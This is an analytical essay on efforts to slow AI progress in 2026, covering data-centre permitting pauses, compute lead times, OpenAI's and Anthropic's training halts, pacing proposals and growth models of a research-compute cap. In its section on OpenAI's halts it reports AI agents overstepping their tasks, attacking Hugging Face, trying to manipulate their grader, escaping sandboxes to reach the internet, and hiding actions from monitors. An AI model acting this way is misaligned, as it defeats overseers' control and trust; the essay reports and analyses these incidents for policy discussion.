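The figure for power plants is optimistic. The largest American plants have historically taken two to six years, and The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) mentions an Oak Ridge report of waits longer than five years for some large gas turbines. Local permitting varies so much by place that an average would mean little. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres.

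Chips are the quickest part of a data centre to obtain and usually the most expensive, and they lose value as better ones appear. A developer whose chips sit idle for lack of electricity loses a lot of money, so some will pay heavily to avoid the delay.

### The Texas pause

ERCOT used to study each large project separately. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* explains that this process was built for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 alone. Neighbouring projects share power lines, so each new request can change the results for the others. ERCOT therefore decided to study the most advanced projects together, in a group called Batch Zero. It expected to publish a transmission plan for the group in autumn 2027.

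By August 2026 developers were requesting 474 gigawatts for more than 1,800 projects, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met. Many of these requests were speculative. To enter Batch Zero, most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt as security, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site this is $50 million, at most half a per cent of the $10–30 billion that Epoch AI associates with data centres of that size. That is a small sum for a developer who intends to build, but it should deter one who only wants a place in the queue.

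On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection and said none could proceed until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose: their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and measures to protect neighbours. The list does not include what the chips would compute. The same day, ERCOT suspended Batch Zero and stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

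The order had wide exemptions. Factories and other large users could still connect, as could data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 megawatts. ERCOT had counted 157 of these smaller projects in April, with combined demand of about 8.8 gigawatts. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the order also might not apply to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to sites that generate all their own power.

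The pause most affected 17 sites that needed only permission to switch on. Their planned demand would have reached 6.6 gigawatts after five years, nearly as much as the 7.0 gigawatts of all the data centres then operating in Texas. Projects at earlier stages probably lost less time. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that ERCOT had already planned most of the checks and brought them forward. ERCOT also asked the utility commission to let up to 23 large projects stay in its stability studies during the audit, so that they could still connect in the first half of 2027.

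In September ERCOT provisionally accepted 362 projects in the queue, totalling 194 gigawatts, and excluded 373, totalling 302 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It was applying eligibility rules that it had adopted before the pause. The head of the utility commission had said in June that much of the demand would never arrive.

That month Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported. Environmental groups soon noticed that some construction permits were still going through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT finished its audit. One of the first permits apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre,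 according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Some reports took this to mean the whole freeze was over. But at the end of November, National Law Review found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, which matters more to most projects. ERCOT was due to report on 10 December. By then Abbott had lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

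### New York's moratorium and the federal push for speed

On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. For up to a year, the state will not issue environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more unless the application was already complete. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that officials will use the time to write common environmental standards. The legislature had passed a broader bill in June, covering sites above 20 megawatts. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill had still not reached Hochul in early December.

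The moratorium affects only a small market. New York has 205 megawatts of operating capacity, compared with 7,036 in Texas and 17,378 in Virginia, according to Getlen (2026) in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. Developers had planned another 9.8 gigawatts in New York, and the data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that the moratorium would probably push investment to other states. But other states are becoming less welcoming. DCD reported in September that Loudoun County, the centre of Virginia's industry, had voted to pause new applications. Developers can also challenge moratoria in court, and Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* notes that several places have withdrawn or replaced theirs after such challenges.

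A few politicians want to use construction limits to govern AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that would halt new data centres nationwide until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. New York and Texas, by contrast, acted over electricity bills, water and grid reliability.

The federal government, by contrast, tried to speed up grid connections for data centres. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers* says that FERC wants operators to handle requests within 90 days, where some now take years. In return, data centres may have to bring their own power, use less when the grid is under stress and pay for upgrades.

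ERCOT is not among the six operators, so these orders could not undo the Texas pause. They have also been slow to produce results elsewhere. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed to curtail power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC did require PJM to offer new kinds of grid service to data centres that sit beside a power plant and agree to limit how much power they draw (National Law Review, 2026, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*).

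### xAI's turbines

A company that can't wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus, its first Memphis data centre, in 122 days. Epoch AI thinks two years would have been typical. xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines there. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said the turbines had no permits, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

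For its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers, and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. According to the NAACP, xAI then installed at least 27 turbines between August and December, with at least 495 megawatts of capacity. An ordinary power plant of that size takes years to build. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports 59 turbines by July 2026, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports 69 by October.

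The NAACP sued in April 2026, and its lawyers say the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security. Judge Debra Brown refused in October. Later that month she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, but she had not yet decided whether to stop them. Meanwhile the state regulator had given some of the turbines another five months because the permanent ones, which have permits, were late.

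xAI promised in August to replace the turbines that lack permits, which could take at least a year. SpaceX has also begun making turbine blades itself. If the NAACP eventually wins, xAI may have to pay penalties, but it will already have had the electricity during the months when its chips were most valuable. Other companies are making similar choices. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, observes that the Texas projects actually going up have their own power, including a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

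### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year of lead time, which is the time between planning a project and using the result. A laboratory can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. At about $3 billion it needs a new data centre, at $10–30 billion a very large one with its own power plant, and at $300 billion new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors don't know what a thousand times more compute would earn, so they will probably pay for ten times more, see whether it brings in revenue and then decide about the next step.

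Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion after

ln(1,000 / 15) / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years,

or around 2030. Adding a single year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI arrives at about 2035 because it lets the delays accumulate, so that each round of investment starts later than it otherwise would. Growth would then average about 1.5× a year. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, if laboratories gave them a larger share of their chips, but that would leave less compute for experiments.

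Taking the middle of each range in this estimate, the longest wait rises from 1.5 years at $3 billion to 2.5 years at $30 billion and 4.5 years at $300 billion. The last increase, which is the largest, is due to chip factories and has little to do with permits. Epoch AI concedes that the true increase could be as small as four months for each tenfold step, and that Colossus shows how much faster a determined company can build.

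Construction in 2026 fits the lead times fairly well. The developer Crusoe began work on the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2024 and planned to complete it in 2026. Kern reports that Oracle had six of the eight buildings by September, and that Epoch AI thinks the last two started up around 1 November. This very large data centre therefore took a little over two years to build.

There is less sign of the slowdown. According to Getlen, Goldman Sachs forecast in mid-2025 that the largest cloud companies would invest $1.15 trillion over the three years to 2027. A year later it thought they might invest $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone. Investors do not seem to be waiting for the results of one step before paying for the next. But much of this money will buy data centres that open in 2028 or later, so it is too early to say that Epoch AI was wrong.

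### Effects on total compute

The audit, the moratoria and FERC's orders were all reactions to demand for AI. Without the Texas pause, some of the 17 finished sites would probably have switched on in the autumn of 2026. The pause reduced total compute only if powered sites were scarcer than chips, in which case chips sat idle until it ended. Otherwise, chips meant for a waiting site could run at another one. xAI would hardly have brought in dozens of turbines on trailers if it could easily have found power elsewhere, which suggests that powered sites were scarce and that the Texas pause probably delayed some compute by a few months. New York's moratorium is very unlikely to have delayed any yet, because a data centre that lacked a permit in July would not have opened by December anyway.

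The effects on location and cost are easier to see. Texas had been on course to overtake Virginia as the largest American market, but Troutman Pepper Locke's *Data Center Backlash Widens as Texas Freezes 474 GW Grid Queue* describes that as much less certain. Developers must pay for more of the grid, and those in a hurry burn gas on site, which favours companies rich enough to build their own power plants. A pause could hold down the total for longer only if it covered most of the large markets at once and included sites with their own generation. No American rule of 2026 did both, and even if one had, developers could have sent some of the chips abroad.

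## The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

The companies that train frontier models can slow progress more directly than a county board or a grid operator can, because they decide when a training run starts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work. Their leaders also called for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping them. If competition leaves AI developers no real choice, as the determinist essay claims, holding back work should have been very hard for them.

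| Step | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | Other kinds of training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's defences |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Training of other models |
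| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Safety research and work on existing models |

### OpenAI's halts

In July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, launched cyber operations against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system grading them. They did little damage. OpenAI responded with the first of its halts, which iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security* reported in August.

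The second halt began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

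OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

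GPT-6.1 Astra was due to succeed OpenAI's flagship model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both holding back this model and pausing internal training as "pacing", though the two have quite different effects. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it and build on it, and OpenAI's published chart of its models apparently includes a later Astra 6.2.

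### Anthropic's delay and its abandoned pledge

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next pre-training run from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company wants the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to this work. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay.

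Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It also says Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, until version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped it because of competition, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet when Anthropic announced the November delay, Amodei wrote that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called six weeks "very substantial" for that reason.

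So Anthropic was able to wait without the comfortable lead that its policy mentions. But a six-week delay that a company chooses and can end at any time is much easier to accept than a promise to stop for as long as its safeguards fall short. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that AI could not be built safely, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did.

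The delay may also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. If its researchers keep improving their methods at 3× a year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 14% more out of each operation, or about 30% more at 10× a year. The January model would then be somewhat better than the November one, unless moving staff to safety work slows the research.

### What the proposals ask for

The proposals began with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition published in July. By September it had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the resulting systems, and says that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. It asks only that the American government support an international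 effort to develop the tools for pacing, and does not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one reason and wrote that AI had also been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Competitors who agree to limit their output may be breaking antitrust law, so he suggested narrow exemptions for cooperation on safety.

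His November essay turns these ideas into five principles for legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models, including those they only train or use internally.
2. Government agencies or authorised third parties must test models and be able to block dangerous ones.
3. Outside evaluators must have access similar to an employee's.
4. A new model must wait before it helps to build its successor.
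5. Regulators must be able to stop the training or release of a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards are inadequate.

The fourth principle is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If every model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most four generations a year, compared with six under a 60-day wait and 26 under a 14-day wait.

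At present the rule would have a limited effect. If one generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. The rule would be much more restrictive if automation shortened the cycle to a few weeks, as Amodei fears. However, it limits only the number of generations, so a laboratory could still make a very large improvement in one.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They want these limits even if alignment succeeds completely, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first one, Altman and Brockman suggest looking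 at whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

The two companies differ most over who should decide. Amodei wants Congress to write the rules, an agency to have the power to block a model, and states to remain free to go further. Altman and Brockman mention no statute or regulator in their statement. They describe common standards that developers work out together, and leave the question of how far AI should surpass human intelligence to "society".

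A standard that no one enforces depends on every major developer choosing to join, and according to the same statement, OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing. But a law has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz doubts that regulators could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't manipulate. He adds that evaluators inside the laboratories have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that established laboratories would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

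Supporters of pacing also disagree on what it means. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and others have set out ways the United States might do it, but ChinaTalk finds that nobody knows exactly what it would look like. ChinaTalk would not count holding back a finished model as pacing, because capabilities keep growing in the meantime, but OpenAI does count it. Two companies could therefore both promise to pace while only one slowed its research.

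### Loss as a speedometer

Any common limit needs a measure that developers can agree on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes one based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. OpenAI calculates log-perplexity by averaging −log p over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws, and a lower value means better prediction.

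The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures. The second column below converts them to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
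| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Loss has an important advantage over training compute as a basis for limits. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold, but they can't weaken a loss threshold in the same way, because a more efficient method lowers the loss itself. But the table also shows that loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI did not know beforehand that these skills would appear at these levels of loss, and Pachocki admits that the company may not be testing for the next ones.

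Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law research at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. He stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. A laboratory could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which owed its gains in mathematics to reinforcement learning, would have shown no progress by this measure.

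The companies also want the measure for different purposes. Kaplan says he wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, while Altman and Brockman want to limit intelligence itself. Their curves are directly comparable only if both companies use the same text. OpenAI tests its models on part of its own codebase, which it could hardly share with competitors. A common limit would require a common test text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret.

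### Would China take the lead?

ChinaTalk's analysis, published in December, argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they depend on American progress. This answers the usual objection to pacing, that China would carry on and overtake the United States. Chinese companies distil American models, buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price, and learn from American work which methods succeed. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

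ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, the United States limits inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute. The Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in compute and a 13-month lead before copying, allow a rough check. On those figures, giving up a quarter of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over one month, giving up half by about three months, and giving up three-quarters by 6.5 months, which is the entire lead that remains after copying.

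This supports ChinaTalk's argument if the cut is moderate and happens only once, but a lasting limit is more dangerous. If American laboratories held their compute constant while China's grew 2.5× a year, their 16-fold advantage would disappear in about three years. Export controls might prevent that growth, and an American limit on inputs would be safer if they did. The compute argument also does not cover limits on automated research. If AI systems speed up AI development, a country that does not use them falls further behind every month.

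In ChinaTalk's second scenario, laboratories keep building but wait longer before releasing their models. If copying saves China six months and American companies hold each model back for another six, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. Withholding a model also stops some copying that other defences miss. OpenAI says that testers' success in recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%, but customers can still see which files a coding agent edits and which tests it runs, and Chinese developers can train on that record.

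Whether released American models would stay ahead of Chinese ones depends on the size of the American advantage in compute. ChinaTalk already assumes that laboratories use new models internally for two months before release, so a further six-month delay would leave the models on sale eight months behind the laboratories' best. The Institute for Progress estimates that China, if it copied nothing, would be about 13 months behind the laboratories' best models, and so five months behind the released ones. But if the American advantage in compute is only five to one, as other estimates suggest, the same calculation would place China about seven and a half months behind the laboratories' best. Chinese companies would then sell slightly better models than American companies, even though American laboratories would still have the most capable systems.

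ChinaTalk makes a good case that the United States could slow down for some months without losing the lead to China. But it assumes that all the main American laboratories slow down together, so it does not show that a single company could do so. OpenAI and Anthropic paused alone, and their closest competitors are American. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but has not said how large it was.

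### Looking for the pauses in the data

No public measure shows a slowdown that can be traced to the pauses, and one shows an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster decline began months before the first pause.

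The pauses could not have shown up in the figures. Halting reinforcement learning does not affect pre-training loss, so the measure that OpenAI proposes for pacing leaves out the kind of training that the company is known to have stopped. Even a complete halt would have been too short to detect, because at the new rate the loss falls by less than 0.005 in 11 days and by about 0.018 in six weeks, compared with a difference of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic's delay will not affect any public measure until the postponed model comes out.

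The reason for the acceleration also matters for judging pauses. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used chips it had not been able to exploit before. OpenAI's numbers fit this account fairly well. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about as large as the whole decline that Cotra and Denain's first line implies up to February 2026, so there was little further progress between GPT-4 and that date. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

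If gw is right, OpenAI went through something like an accidental pause in pre-training and then recovered much of the progress it had missed. Researchers use the term "overhang" for the unused potential that builds up when hardware or algorithms improve during a restriction, which makes progress faster once the restriction ends. A deliberate pause could have the same result. How much a company catches up would depend on whether it kept buying chips and improving its methods during the pause, as OpenAI presumably did.

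Anthropic's models also began improving faster. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites a METR report that they improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), is sceptical. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reasoning training a year later.

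Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines how long a task OpenAI's systems can complete with 80% reliability in the company's real research work. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. Both of OpenAI's training halts fell within that period, but Naam attributes the shortfall to real work being messier than benchmarks. The shortfall also doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed.

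Public trends could reveal a much longer slowdown. The doublings that nostalgebraist describes became visible after many months of releases, so outsiders would probably also notice if a company halved its pace for a year, especially if a rival had not slowed down. An outsider checking a pause of a few weeks would need the company's records of when runs started and how its chips were being used, which evaluators with an employee's access could see.

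### How far restraint went

OpenAI's pause was a response to its own technology. It stopped training because its agents had escaped their limits and it could not contain them. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a laboratory can choose its own pace, although Amodei had already cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. Without these decisions, the two companies would probably have been a few weeks further along by the end of the year. OpenAI would also have released GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it affected who could use a new model more than how fast OpenAI could build the next one.

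The pauses also shifted some effort from capabilities to security and alignment. This shift may outlast the delays, since OpenAI has rebuilt its training systems to work without the internet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet paused long enough to lose its place at the frontier. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safeguards in January, it will have to decide whether to wait longer while its competitors train their next models.

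## A cap on research compute, worked through in growth models

Outsiders had few ways to check the pauses of 2026. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project propose a longer slowdown that auditors could verify. AI companies would disclose how they use their compute and then move much of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

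Researchers usually make such estimates with growth models, which are small sets of equations linking compute, research and capability. Working through the basic equations by hand shows which assumptions the estimated year depends on.

### What the auditors would measure

A company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours and the data. It would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, using both AI and people, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. An independent auditor would check the result. On Dean and Larsen's website for the plan, they suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. They illustrate the change with an example company:

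| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit of about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The figures are rounded, so they don't quite add up to 100%.)

Capability research here includes training, experiments, making training data and running AI systems that help with any of these. A job counts even if it also makes models safer. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define this category precisely and aren't very confident in any single detail. A company could rent chips that the auditor never sees, or pass off capability work as something else. They think the basic method would fail against a company trying hard to cheat, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%.

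AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposes a rule that avoids having to distinguish safety research from capability research. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that used the safety share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might then keep the company's best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful.

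### The equations

The first equation is for effective compute, E:

E = A × C

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability needs half as much training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers one way to measure A. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

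The second equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones and describes how fast A grows:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

R is research effort, and the exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a laboratory whose algorithms have become four times as efficient needs twice the effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

The third equation describes research effort:

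R = L^a × K^b

L is labour, which can include AI systems as well as people, and K is the compute available for research. The exponents a and b give the weight of each. With b = 0.5, four times the compute doubles the research effort. (I.e. the formulas leave out constants that only set the units.)

Economists estimate β from historical data. If compute were the only research input and grew at a steady rate, the growth rate of A would settle at b/β times that of compute, with both rates measured in logarithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithms improved about 3.5× a year. Their data on OpenAI imply that its research compute grew about 3.3× a year, so b/β is close to 1. If b is 0.5, β is about 0.5 too. But laboratories also hired many more researchers over the same years. If they contributed much, the same progress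 took more research effort, so β must be higher.

The compute exponent b is harder to estimate, because staff and compute grew together. One approach is to infer it from budgets. In an equation of this form, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget between inputs in proportion to their exponents, so equal spending on researchers and compute would imply equal exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists this split between researchers and compute among the most important figures that AI companies have not published. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simply assumes an exponent of 0.5, which the following example also uses.

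### Why the delay is about a year

Cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3. With b = 0.5, research effort falls by a factor of √4.3, or about 2.1, so research runs at about 48% of its former pace.

The company continues to buy chips, however. If its total compute triples every year, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one after

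ln 4.3 / ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years.

From then on, the company has as much research compute as it had when the cap began. It stays 1.3 years behind where it would have been.

The delay to a particular milestone can be shorter. Gan shows that how far research has got depends only on the effort accumulated so far, so a capped company reaches a milestone once it has accumulated the same effort as an uncapped one. Suppose an uncapped company would reach the milestone t years after the cap begins. If its compute triples yearly and b = 0.5, the capped company reaches it after T years, where

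3^(T/2) − 1 = 2.1 × (3^(t/2) − 1).

For t = 2, the right-hand side is about 4.1, and T is almost exactly 3. An intelligence explosion due in January 2029 would therefore happen about a year later, which agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate.

| Growth in total compute | Delay to a milestone due in 1 year | Delay to a milestone due in 2 years | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 26 months | No limit |
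| 2.2× a year | 9 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 3× a year | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 4× a year | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |

The 2.2× figure is the growth of OpenAI's compute in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, while Gan assumes 4×. If slow construction reduces compute growth, as Epoch AI expects, the same cap will provide more time.

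The top row describes a company whose compute would not have grown even without a cap. For a growing company, a law that fixed the amount of research compute instead of its share would cause much longer delays. If uncapped compute tripled yearly and the law held capability research to 15% of today's total, a milestone due in one year would slip by about 21 months, and one due in two years by about five and a half years. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap of this kind on total research compute, and argues that taxes on AI output, moratoria on data centres and six-month training pauses would all have significant drawbacks. Companies would probably accept a percentage cap more easily, because they could continue to grow. But anyone who wants more than a year or so of delay from a percentage cap has to keep lowering it. To hold capability research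 compute constant while total compute triples yearly, a 15% cap would have to fall to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two.

### Smaller training runs

The example so far considers only research, but the cap also covers training. A laboratory that cuts its next training run by a factor of 4.3 needs algorithms 4.3 times as efficient to get the same effective compute. Its existing models don't get worse, though, and it can keep training them.

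One way to include both facts is to treat capability as a stock, to which each year's training adds an amount equal to that year's training compute times the current efficiency of algorithms. Suppose a laboratory's compute for research and training falls by a factor k and then stays constant. In the long run, it progresses more slowly by a factor of

N = k^((b + β)/(1 + β)).

With b and β both 0.5, N is k^(2/3). The 15% cap then slows progress 2.6-fold rather than 2.1-fold, and a tenfold cut slows it 4.6-fold rather than 3.2-fold. The slowdown is greater because a laboratory with less training compute needs better algorithms to reach each capability, and these get harder to find. If ideas got harder to find very quickly, N would approach k, and a tenfold cut would slow progress almost tenfold.

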